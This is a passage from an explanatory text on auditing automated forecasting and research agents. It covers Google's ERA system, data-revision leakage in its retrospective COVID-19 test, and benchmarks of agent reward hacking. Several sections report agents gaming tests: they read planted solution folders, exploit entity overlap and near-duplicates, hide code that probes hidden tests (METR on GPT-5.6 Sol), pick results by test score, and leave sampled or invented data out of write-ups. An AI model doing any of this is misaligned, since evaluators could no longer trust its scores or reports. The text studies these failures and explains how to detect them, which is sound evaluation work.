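Aygün and colleagues first tested ERA retrospectively, on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season. The forecasts covered 52 states and territories for the current week and the following three. For each forecasting period, ERA searched for programs and selected one by its performance over the preceding six weeks. The resulting forecasts, called Google Retrospective, had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC ensemble, and did better than the ensemble in most states and territories.

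This design avoids a common error because the program for each period was chosen before its score on that period was known. But ERA also reproduced other teams' methods, combined them and invented new ones, and the paper reported that 14 of the resulting models beat the CDC ensemble. A referee in the *Peer Review File* asked whether the validation data had given any sign of which models would do best on the test data. The referee also noted that the test period for these models lasted three weeks, and that the CDC ensemble had beaten Google Retrospective during that period.

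A health department has to choose a model beforehand, so a list of models that did well afterwards is of little use to it. Three weeks in 52 places give 156 combinations, but admissions in different states often rise and fall together, so these combinations provide much less independent evidence than 156 separate results would. With many models to compare, some will look good over such a short period by luck. To answer the referee, the researchers could report the test score of the model with the best validation score, and could also plot validation scores against test scores for all the models. In the second round, the referee asked for the validation results alongside the test results.

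The same referee said ERA might have been lucky with the period. When few people are in hospital, a program can score well by predicting a low constant value with narrow intervals. Submitting such a forecast would have been a useful control. After seeing plots of the predictions, the referee thought the clearest advantage of ERA's forecasts was their narrower intervals, which still usually contained the outcome.

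### Corrected data in the retrospective test

A different explanation for the narrow intervals emerged after publication. Hospitals report late and correct earlier reports, so a week's admissions figure can change for some time afterwards. The teams in the CDC hub had to forecast from the figures available that week, while ERA's forecasts used the corrected ones.

Data revisions can greatly change a program's measured error. Suppose a state first reports 60 admissions for last week, later corrects this to 100, and the following week has 105. A program that repeats the last figure is wrong by 45 in real time, but by only 5 in a retrospective test that uses the corrected figure.

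Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained the replication data from Aygün and colleagues and grouped the forecasts by how much the last available figure later changed. In each group, they divided Google Retrospective's average WIS by the CDC ensemble's, so a ratio below 1 means ERA did better.

| Later change in the last available figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS relative to the CDC ensemble |
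|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the figures barely changed, ERA had no advantage. Overall, ERA's average score was 25.9 and the ensemble's was 29.1, a ratio of 0.89. The nine combinations of place and week with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference (9 × 101 = 909 points, out of about 1,430 × 3.2 = 4,576). In those nine, ERA averaged 88 and the ensemble 189. Another 28% of the difference came from the forecasts dated 28 December 2024, in a holiday period when corrections are common.

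Leaked corrections are the best explanation for most of ERA's 11% gain, because ERA had no gain where the data stayed almost the same. Bracher and Funk conclude that they explain virtually the whole gain, which is slightly more than the table alone can support. ERA still had an advantage of 8% where the figures changed by 1% to 5%, and its overall advantage was 7% without the most heavily corrected group. Holiday weeks may also be hard to forecast for other reasons, so a better program might gain most there even without leakage. Running ERA again on snapshots of the data as they stood each week would settle the question.

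Matching the CDC ensemble would still be a good result, as Bracher and Funk acknowledge. But the comparison could not establish with certainty that the ensemble had been matched, because the ensemble's forecasts were based on worse information.

Aygün and colleagues split their data by date, but later information still leaked in. The six validation weeks probably came from the same corrected records as the test weeks. If so, the search favoured programs that relied on the latest figure, and that reliance also raised their test scores. In real time, before corrections arrive, it could make them less accurate. The leak resembles the bakery's bags column, except that here the column had the right name and date, and only its values included later corrections.

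### The live season of 2025–26

Submitting forecasts before the outcome exists removes this problem without relying on a container or instructions. The agent cannot look up next month's admissions, the model cannot have seen them in training, and the team cannot accidentally supply a corrected figure that nobody has reported yet.

Google entered FluSight when it opened in November 2025 and submitted weekly flu forecasts for every state, up to four weeks ahead. It also joined the hubs for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious chest infections in infants and older people, in late 2025. The CDC's RSV hub was new, and Martinson and colleagues describe RSV as a "cold start" with little data.

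Each submission fixed that week's forecasts in advance, but a team can change its program between weeks. A season's average therefore measures the team and its system together, unless the team also freezes the code. Martinson and colleagues describe their system as autonomous because it generated, tested and improved the forecasting models without experts tuning them by hand, while an automated judge checked that the code followed the intended scientific theories. People still ran the project, and the method had changed since the retrospective test. Bracher and Funk point out that the new version combined several models instead of selecting one.

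The change makes the referee's question about selection less important. Six weeks of data may be too few to identify the best of several similar programs, but an ensemble can be used without identifying it. If one program predicts 20 admissions too many and another predicts 10 too few, their average is only 5 too high. The gain disappears when all the programs err in the same direction, so it helps that the models, according to Martinson and colleagues, used diverse methods.

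Martinson and colleagues report that this ensemble "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC ensembles. Google Research announced in May 2026 that its forecasts had the best season-averaged accuracy for flu, COVID-19 and RSV. Both can be true, since a forecaster can have the best season average while only matching the ensemble in many weeks. Neither of Google's two announcements identifies the weeks or states where the CDC ensemble did better. A health department would want to know whether these include the weeks around the peak.

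The results for the three viruses differ in how much support they have:

- For flu, the field was large, and a group outside the project also scored the forecasts. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), a report from Carnegie Mellon University's forecasting group, includes two Google models among several dozen competitors.
- For COVID-19, Google's forecasts were at or near the top of a public leaderboard in April, as they were for flu. Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician who runs both leaderboards, was a consultant on Google's project and is an author of the paper by Martinson and colleagues. This matters less than it would with subjective ratings, because anyone with the submitted forecasts and the admissions data can recompute the scores.
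- For RSV, Google Research stated in April that there was no public leaderboard and relied on its own analysis, although its May announcement mentions public leaderboards for all three viruses. The ensemble also had few members. CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* lists only four groups that contributed hospital forecasts in one week, so beating this ensemble may be easier than beating the one for flu.

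The CDC ensemble was also only a partly external baseline. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's ensemble among the contributing models. This probably makes Google's lead look smaller, because a good member improves the joint forecast. Suppose three other models each predict 12 admissions too many and Google's predicts 8 too many. A simple average of the three is off by 12. Adding Google's model reduces that error to 11, so Google's lead shrinks from 4 to 3. The effect is smaller with dozens of flu models, because each one has little influence on the average.

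A late entry or missing forecasts can also distort a season's average. If a typical error is 10 in quiet weeks and 50 near the peak, a team that submits only in quiet weeks will look excellent. Delphi therefore also compares forecasters over a common set of forecasts, and drops one model from that comparison because it covered too few forecast periods. For COVID-19 and RSV, fair season averages for both Google and the CDC ensemble have to start when Google's forecasts start.

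The size of the live lead can't be compared with the 11% from the retrospective test, because the retrospective scores used raw admissions and the rankings that Google published in April used logarithms. The viruses, the season and ERA's method also differed. The live results are good evidence that the newer system can forecast well, but they don't show that the older one beat the CDC ensemble in 2024–25.

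### What future data leave open

Real-time forecasting cannot correct a metric failure like the one on the bakery's sold-out days. The CDC notes that the RSV admissions used in its hub may differ from those in RSV-NET, another surveillance system. If hospitals in one state consistently fail to report some patients, the best-scoring program will predict too few admissions.

One season is also a small sample, however many forecasts it contains. An unexpected surge in one state will cause errors in several successive forecasts, and neighbouring states may have the same surge. The three viruses are not independent tests either, because the same team used the same general system and similar reporting channels for all of them in the same winter.

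Suppose two forecasters are equally good and each has an even chance of winning any season. The probability that one of them, named in advance, wins three seasons in a row is 1/8, or 12.5%. It would take five straight wins to bring this below 5%. This rough calculation doesn't include the size of each win, so a large and steady lead could be convincing sooner, but first place in a single season is weak evidence of lasting superiority.

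Earlier seasons also give reason for caution. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that performance varied from season to season and that no type of model consistently beat the others. The CDC's flu ensemble was among the best every year, a record of reliability that a newcomer lacks. Beating the ensemble is still hard. Only 6 of 23 models beat even the simple baseline in the 2021–22 season, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024). The decade study also found that teams with more years of participation tended to forecast more accurately, which makes Google's result in its first flu season more impressive.

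The winter of 2025–26 did not test how the system performs in a severe or unusual epidemic. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* (2026) classifies the flu season as moderate. The peak rate of RSV admissions was 3.0 per 100,000 people, down from 3.9 the winter before and close to what the agency had expected. A program that assumes each winter will resemble recent ones can do well in such a season but fail when a new variant spreads in summer.

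The next season has begun, and CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) includes a forecast for the week ending 21 November 2026. Google could submit an unchanged copy of last season's ensemble alongside its current one. If the old copy did almost as well, the programs would have continued to work for a second winter. If it did much worse, the first season's success would have depended more on continuing revision of the system.

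## Auditing the winning program and counting flagged runs

Evaluators can inspect the winning code and the search record on the day the search ends, while they may have to wait months for future data. An audit can also explain a score. A test on fresh days may show that the bakery's program does worse, but evaluators have to read its code to find out why.

### The order of an audit

The cheapest checks should come first, because a program that fails them may not need the others.

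1. *Rerun the program from a clean start.* At the bakery, this lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.90.
2. *Trace the data the program reads.* The auditor compares the files, columns and rows it uses with those the task allowed.
3. *Remove its parts one at a time.* The change in score shows which part carries the gain.
4. *Read the record of the search.* The auditor checks what the agent tried, which files it opened and why it kept the winner.
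5. *Look for runs missing from the report.* The auditor compares the reported runs with records that the agent did not write, such as the bill for using the model.

For the second step, an operating system can log every file a program opens, but file names are not enough because a program can open the right file and use only part of it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found this when they tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry a research project from plan to written paper. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so an honest method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported 100%. In these runs and two others, the system had used a small sample of the data or made up a new dataset, which the finished papers sometimes did not mention. It had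 not trained on the test data.

The third step requires a few more runs of the scoring program. Suppose the bakery's program has four parts, and the bakery scores it four times, leaving out a different part each time.

| Version | 500 search days | 230 fresh days |
|---|---|---|
| Complete program | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Without the weekday average | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Without the weather adjustment | 0.89 | 0.85 |
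| Without the list of school holidays | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Without the corrections for single dates | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The corrections for single dates add 0.04 on the search days and nothing on fresh days, so they are memorised answers and the bakery can delete them. The weather adjustment adds 0.01 on fresh days, or about two days out of 230, which could be chance.

An auditor who removes one part at a time can miss a shortcut that the program contains twice. If one part uses the day's count of paper bags and another uses the day's count of receipts, deleting either one barely changes the score, because the other still reveals the answer. The auditor should also start from the simplest version and add the parts back one by one.

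Some gains can't be detected from the final code alone. An agent may try 300 starting values for a random-number generator and keep the one that happens to score best. The finished program contains only that harmless-looking number, so an auditor needs the record of the search to find the other 299.

The last step matters because research agents often choose which results to report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments in which the same experiment was best on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test scores. A system that chose by validation score would have made the same choice both times. The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the best validation score in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It chose the experiment with the worst validation score in no trials before the reversal and 49% after it, when that experiment had the best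 test score. Agent Laboratory showed a weaker bias towards high test scores. A reader who sees only the chosen experiment can't tell that its test score is no longer a held-out result.

### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues also measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the paper. For each of four problems, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to say which ones did. Random guessing would be right half the time.

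| Problem | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than guessing when it had only the paper. Adding the logs and code helped most with leaks, plausibly because a leak is usually a few lines of code left out of the paper. Natural examples were rare, so the researchers planted many of the leaks and misused metrics, and planted ones may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The auditor received the logs and code together, so it is unclear which helped more.

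Even with an accuracy of 74%, most of an auditor's flags can be wrong if few projects are faulty. The better-informed auditor flagged 78.3% of the faulty projects and 30.0% of the sound ones. If only 100 of 1,000 projects were faulty, it would flag 78 of those and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 22% of its flags would be right. The flags could help people decide which runs to read first, but the number of flags would be a poor estimate of the number of faulty runs.

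Some checks do not need a language model to judge the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents in a commercial system that passed 100% of their test cases by reading stored answers, when their true pass rate was 68%. The test suites were small and the figures come from single runs, but the remedies take little effort. One is to let a failed mechanical check always override a model's approval. Another is the *canary case*, a test that no honest agent can pass. For example, the bakery could record 347 loaves for a day on which it sold 212. A program that forecasts 347 for that day has probably read the answers, and several such matches would leave little doubt.

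### Shortcuts planted in the data

To measure how often agents take a shortcut, researchers can build one into a task. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in the data of three machine-learning tasks, not in the scoring program. The agent received training data and a public test set, and had to improve its score on the public set. The researchers then scored the final program on a hidden set without the shortcut.

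- *Overlapping entities.* Each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the same entities appear in the training and public test data. A program can look up an entity's earlier values instead of predicting from the row's features.
- *Near-duplicates.* Each public test row has almost identical copies in the training data, with the same answer.
- *No signal.* The labels are coin flips, so no honest program can expect to get more than 50% right.

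In the first task, about 40% of the variance in the answers comes from the features, 40% from a fixed offset for each entity and 20% from noise. A program that learns the features perfectly leaves 60% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error is √0.6, or 0.77 standard deviations. A program that averages an entity's four training rows captures the offset too. It is left with the noise variance in the test row and a quarter as much from the average, so its error is √(0.20 + 0.05), or 0.50. On the hidden set, which contains only new entities, the program that learned the features still has an error of 0.77, while a pure lookup can only predict the overall average, with an error of 1.00.

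Seven agents each made 180 runs on datasets of 100 to 100,000 rows. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged each run from its logs, code and scores, including the score on the hidden set. They found *reward hacking*, the paper's term for an inflated score that misses the intended goal, in 57.1% of judgements. The rate was 82.5% for overlapping entities, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for the task without signal. By agent, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate is partly misleading because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs; in the others, its rate was 46.8%.

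In half of the runs, the prompt also told the agent to avoid leaks, duplicates, entity overlap and similar shortcuts. This lowered the average rate by 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for much of the change, with a drop of 24.4 points. Four of the other agents showed no clear change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, which could be chance. In many cases, the prompt changed only what the agent wrote about the shortcut. Among matched pairs of runs that used a shortcut under both prompts, the agent described its method as invalid or questionable in 26.5% of runs with the added instruction, compared with 9.7% without it. An auditor should therefore read the agent's notes, which sometimes point to the problem.

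### Judge error and boundary cases

The two judges agreed on 93.6% of the runs, and a third model from another company gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%. This agreement does not show that the judges were accurate, because they all saw the same evidence and followed the same instructions. People labelled 31 runs, mostly difficult ones, and each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 clear cases. In five of the difficult cases, both judges gave the same answer and the person disagreed. Because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, these figures do not give an error rate for the whole study.

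The rate of flagged runs depends at least as much on the definition of reward hacking as on the judges' mistakes. The instructions barred agents from using the public test labels except through the scoring program. In the task without signal, agents often read the labels anyway and used them to compare models. Prasad and colleagues told the judges not to count this as reward hacking unless it affected the submitted program. Counting every forbidden use of the labels would have given a rate above 16.3%.

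The judges' instructions also counted ordinary optimisation as hacking if it happened to inflate the score. The smallest version of the task has only 20 public test rows, so a random guesser's accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The best of 20 such guessers would score about 71%, by the approximation given earlier for the best of N scores. An agent could reach this by following its instructions to keep any change that improved the score. Whether to call the result hacking or luck depends on how much luck the judge allows for. In this task, the Claude judge flagged 11.7% of the runs and the GPT judge flagged 21.0%.

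Looking up an entity's past values can be legitimate. If a shop wants to forecast what its regular customers will buy, each customer's average is a sensible starting point. It fails only when the customers are new, and the basic prompt did not say that they would be. The result is still metric gaming in the sense used here, because the score overstates performance on the hidden set, but it is weaker evidence that the agent knew it was doing something wrong. The researchers found some awareness in 92.4% of the runs that both judges flagged, but this includes general remarks about overfitting. Agents explicitly questioned the method's validity in only 16.6% of those runs.

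### Traps that record access

Planted files can remove the need for a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder named "admin", containing the task's solution and tests, to each of 89 command-line tasks. A program recorded when anyone opened or changed these files. Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table shows how often they opened the planted files under three of those sets.

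| Agent | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

For every agent except Gemini, the general warning cut the rate by between 40% and 55%, much more than the warning in BAITBENCH did. The agents differ, but the type of shortcut may also matter. It is easier to recognise a folder of solutions as off limits than to notice that a standard statistical method is exploiting duplicate rows.

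Roth and colleagues call their method "sound but not complete". Every flag corresponds to a real access, but an agent that finds the solution online or exploits a weak test does not access the folder, so the system records its run as clean. The true rate of reward hacking on these tasks is therefore at least as high as the recorded rate. This holds only if every access counts as hacking. Some agents that received no warning may just have been exploring, because the note in the folder described its contents and did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The lower bound also applies only to tasks with such a folder, which gives agents an opportunity that the original tasks do not.

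Of the runs with a general warning in which an agent opened the files, half had their first access in the first quarter of the run. An auditor who reads only the last part of a long log would miss many of these first accesses. Agents also opened the files more often in harder tasks, so it makes sense to read those logs first.

A model's cheating rate on one set of traps is a poor guide to its rate on another. Roth and colleagues also tested four of the agents on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, and on EvilGenie. The agents cheated on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and on at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four with the planted folder and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had already found such differences in the text-based games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, where GLM-5.1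 read a hidden solution in 10% of its trials and its opponent's private instructions in 60%. Rates on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, may likewise not carry over to other tests. They range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

### How the rule for flagged runs can decide the result

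After an audit flags runs, evaluators have to decide how to score them, as METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. BAITBENCH's definition also covers honest optimisation with a misleading result, so the two cheating rates are not comparable. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

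| Rule for flagged attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The last figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and the upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The choice of rule also changes the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the standard rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The figure of over 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

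An invented example shows how the results can differ so much. A model makes ten attempts at tasks of each length, and most of the flagged attempts are at the long tasks.

| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Flagged | Success rate if flagged runs fail | If discarded | If they succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
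| 16 hours | 3 | 3 | 4 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 64 hours | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

If flagged runs count as failures, the success rate crosses 50% between 4 and 16 hours, at about 8 hours on a logarithmic scale. If the evaluator discards them, the rate falls to 50% at 16 hours, but that figure is based on only six attempts, and two remain at 64 hours. If they count as successes, the rate never falls to 50%, so the horizon is beyond the longest task.

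Each way of counting flagged runs assumes something about how the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting them as failures assumes it would always have failed. This is a sensible penalty for cheating, but it can understate ability. For example, the model that copied solutions on SWE-Bench Pro still solved about two thirds of those tasks without GitHub. Counting flagged runs as successes assumes the model would always have succeeded. Discarding them assumes it would have done as well as in its other attempts at tasks of the same length, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

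The best solution is to close the loophole and repeat the flagged runs. Where that is too expensive, counting the flagged runs as failures gives a lower limit on the honest success rate and counting them as successes gives an upper limit, provided the flags are correct. If the limits are close together, the choice of rule hardly matters. For Sol, they were so far apart that METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

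METR published new measurements in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The measurements include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks can extend the range of the measurement, but evaluators still have to decide how to count an attempt that cheats.

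### What a report should state

Suppose the bakery runs its search ten times. Seven of the winning programs pass the audit and score 0.86 on average on fresh days. The other three estimate sales from the count of paper bags, which staff record only after closing, and score 0.98. If a program failed, the bakery would fall back on the manager's habit, which scores 0.85, so a flagged run that counts as a failure gets 0.85.

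| Rule for the three flagged runs | Average score | Lead over the manager's habit |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 0.857 | 0.007 |
| Discard | 0.860 | 0.010 |
| Accept the scores | 0.896 | 0.046 |

The bakery's report should give the number of runs the bakery started, including any that crashed or that it stopped early, and the number it flagged. The report should also name the rule the bakery applied and give the result under the other two. If the report included only the last line, the search's gain would appear more than six times as large as under the strictest rule.

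The bakery should choose the rule before it sees the scores, so that it can't pick whichever rule makes the program look best. The report should also state how the bakery defines a violation, who or what flagged the runs, and how often that auditor was wrong on cases with a known answer. It should include this information even when no runs are flagged, because an auditor that misses most exploits can also report zero.

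Readers also need to know who could change the report. METR says OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on Sol, and OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

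## A worked judgement: software for single-cell data

ERA's programs for single-cell biology are a good case for trying these checks because much of the evidence is public. Aygün and colleagues' main claim, first in their 2025 preprint and then in *Nature*, is that 40 of ERA's programs beat every published method on an open leaderboard.

### How ERA chooses what to revise

ERA gives a language model a description of the task, the metric and the data, and the model writes a Python program. ERA runs the program in an isolated environment, scores it and adds it to a tree, where each program is a child of the one it revises. It then picks a program from anywhere in the tree, shows the model its code, score and output, and asks for a better version.

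The rule is to pick the program with the highest value of

rank score + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + v)

Here n is the number of programs in the tree, and the rank score runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best. For each program, v counts the program itself and all its descendants, and N is the sum of v over the tree. The constant c was 1 in all the experiments. The first term favours good programs, and the second favours programs that ERA has seldom built on.

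Suppose the tree has 100 programs with an average of eight ancestors each. N is then 100 + 800 = 900, and √N is 30. If the best program already has 29 descendants, its value is 1 + 0.01 × 30/31, or about 1.01. A program with no descendants gets a bonus of 0.01 × 30/2 = 0.15. ERA therefore selects it over the leader if its rank score is above 0.86, which is the case for any of the 14 best programs.

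Using ranks limits how much a scoring error can affect the search. A program that gets a perfect score through a bug has a rank score of 1, the same as a program that reached the top legitimately. But at the end ERA returns the program with the highest actual score, so it would still return the one that benefited from the bug.

The researchers usually stopped at 300 to 1,000 programs because the best score had levelled off by then. Each single-cell search produced 500 programs and took about seven hours.

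Before the scientific tasks, some of the team spent about six months improving ERA on Kaggle competitions. They scored it by submitting its predictions to Kaggle, so the public leaderboard was their search data. ERA's Kaggle percentile is therefore a weak guide to its performance elsewhere. The scientific tasks are a better test, since the researchers say they made no major changes to ERA for those tasks.

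One of the Kaggle prompts included the line "investigate the data for potential leaks". The line appeared among tips for going beyond standard methods, so it reads more like advice to use leaks than to avoid them. The researchers list this prompt only for Kaggle, but anyone adapting it for a scientific task should remove the line.

### The single-cell experiment

Nearly 300 tools exist for batch integration, which combines single-cell data from different laboratories. The public benchmark OpenProblems used 13 metrics to compare 15 of the leading methods on six datasets totalling 1,747,937 cells.

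The benchmark also includes control submissions. One negative control shuffles the cells within each batch and integrates nothing. A positive control places each cell according to its known type, with a little random jitter. For each metric and dataset, the benchmark scales every method's score so that the worst control gets 0 and the best gets 1, and limits scores to that range. The overall score is the average of all 78 results (13 metrics on six datasets). If a program crashes or a metric can't be computed, that result counts as 0.

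ERA searched on a dataset outside the benchmark. The researchers filtered a public collection for datasets of healthy human cells with at least ten cell types, seven donors and two measurement techniques that also occur in the benchmark. They chose one of the 22 remaining datasets by hand and drew two separate samples of 20,000 cells from it. The first sample guided each search and determined its winner. For the 11 basic methods, they ran three searches each and used the second sample to choose among the three winners. They scored the chosen program on the six benchmark datasets only after this selection.

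The 11 basic methods were nine published ones, a tenth whose code was not public, and a search without advice. For the published methods, a model summarised each paper and ERA received the summary as a starting idea. The researchers then used ERA to combine every pair of the 11, which gave 55 more programs. Two other Google systems, Gemini Deep Research and AI co-scientist, supplied the remaining 21 ideas.

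| Source of the idea | Programs | Beat every published method |
|---|---|---|
| Basic methods | 11 | 6 |
| Combinations of two basic methods | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 |
| All | 87 | 40 |

Eight of the nine reimplementations scored higher than the originals. The best program started from a method called BBKNN and scored 14% higher than the best published method, ComBat.

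ComBat dates from 2007 and was designed for microarrays, an older technology. It adjusts each gene's measurements so that their average and spread are similar in every batch. BBKNN, short for batch balanced k-nearest neighbours, changes the graph that links similar cells and leaves the measurements as they are. It finds each cell's nearest neighbours separately in every batch, so cells from different laboratories become linked.

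ERA's program does both. It applies ComBat, reduces the corrected data to at most 100 dimensions, and finds up to ten neighbours per batch for each cell. It then keeps the 50 closest, so a full list includes cells from at least five batches.

### Does the metric reward good integration?

The benchmark's controls set a sensible minimum, but its positive control is a questionable ideal because it gathers all cells of one type in a tight cluster, much as Islander does. It therefore has the same weakness as Islander when used as a map of developing cells. Three of the 12 metrics named in one of the prompts are also silhouette scores, which have the flaws described earlier.

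A biology referee in the *Peer Review File* raised two further problems. The first is that the cell-type labels come from clusters that other models produced, so there is no clear ground truth. Suppose a clustering algorithm mistakenly split one cell type in two and biologists then named both halves. A program that reproduces the split would score better than one that correctly keeps the cells together. Testing on new datasets would not reveal the error if their labels came from similar algorithms.

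The second problem is that integration may remove real biological differences. In the search dataset, each donor counted as a batch, but donors differ in more than how a laboratory handled their cells. Suppose a gene's activity averages 12 in patients with a disease and 10 in healthy donors. If ComBat moves every donor's average to about 11, the batches mix better, but the effect of the disease disappears. ERA's program gives ComBat the batch labels but no information about disease, so nothing in that step protects the difference.

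The search had little chance of detecting this, because its dataset contained only healthy donors. One of the six test datasets covers diabetic kidney disease, but better mixing would raise the score there too if the benchmark treats each donor as a batch. The referee preferred measuring the same sample side by side on different equipment, since any difference would then be technical.

The same referee considered most of the gains minimal and the largest one modest, but accepted that ERA had improved the metric as directed. The *Peer Review File* contains no reply to this referee.

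The 14% figure also depends on the scale. Suppose ComBat scored 0.50 and ERA's program scored 0.57, which is 14% more. If a control that integrates nothing scored 0.30, ComBat would beat it by 0.20 and ERA's program by 0.27, a 35% larger improvement. Neither percentage measures how much a biologist would gain. ERA's program also did worse than the published BBKNN on two of the 13 metrics, which could matter to someone whose work depends on what those two measure.

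### Separation from the test data

Another referee warned that systems like ERA can exploit spurious correlations or engage in reward hacking. The researchers agreed that this was a risk, but replied that they had kept test scores away from the agents and that the test set was "orders of magnitude larger and quite different" compared with the search data.

The first part of that reply is a strong safeguard, because each search scored all 500 of its programs on data other than the test datasets. The second part needs qualification. The six test datasets together have about 87 times as many cells as the sample that guided the search, but on average each has only about 15 times as many. The researchers also chose the search dataset for its "similar characteristics" and processed it in the same way. However, the test includes mouse cells, while the search used only human ones, so the programs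 did have to work on some new kinds of data.

Leaderboard results did influence the experiment. The researchers left out six large pretrained models because they did poorly on the benchmark, where only one of the six had beaten a control that performs no integration. They also left out a method that trains on the cell-type labels, which was right because the metrics use those labels. ERA therefore started from ideas already known to do fairly well on the test data. This is reasonable for someone who wants good software, but it makes the success rate of 40 in 87 higher than it would be with an unfiltered set of ideas.

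ERA's model could also see the code for the metrics. Comments in the winning program name the metrics that will evaluate its map and note which entries the evaluation software reads. The program returns a corrected map and a separate graph of neighbours, whereas the original BBKNN corrects only the graph. Part of the gain over BBKNN may therefore come from correcting the map that some of the metrics score. This shows that the program was written with this evaluation in mind, but it isn't cheating, since users often need both outputs.

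Outside the single-cell task, ERA has found shortcuts of the kind the referee feared. Aygün and colleagues describe a search for models of neural activity in a simulated zebrafish. The unconstrained search produced models that predicted well by relying on statistical shortcuts. When the researchers supplied a wiring diagram of the neurons, the search recovered the real mechanism. They could recognise the shortcuts because the fish was simulated and they knew the correct answer, which nobody has for real single-cell data.

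### Overfitting and crashes

Three searches tried 500 programs each, which gave 1,500 chances for a program to fit the first sample of 20,000 cells by luck. This can lead to the wrong choice of program, though it does not inflate the reported scores, which come from other datasets. The second sample protects against only part of the problem because it comes from the same donors and laboratories, so a program that suits that dataset's peculiarities will do well on both samples.

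Programs that worked on the small samples of 20,000 cells sometimes failed to produce results on the much larger test datasets. The worst of the three BBKNN searches produced a program for which only 30 of the 78 results could be computed, so its overall score could not exceed 0.38. The worst programs for two other methods yielded 45 and 57 results. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure did not select against programs that ran out of memory or time.

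They also compared the programs using only the results that the published method and all three replicates had produced. This is a fair way to compare integration quality, but a laboratory with 300,000 cells also needs the program to finish. A simple precaution would have been to copy the 20,000 cells 15 times and reject any program that could not process the enlarged file. The test would still measure running time and memory use, even though the scores on duplicated cells would be meaningless.

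### Which baseline ERA beat

ComBat's published score is an external baseline. The researchers also used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, to tune the published methods on the search data, within ranges that experts chose. ERA's programs still showed improvements, so tuning alone probably does not explain the results.

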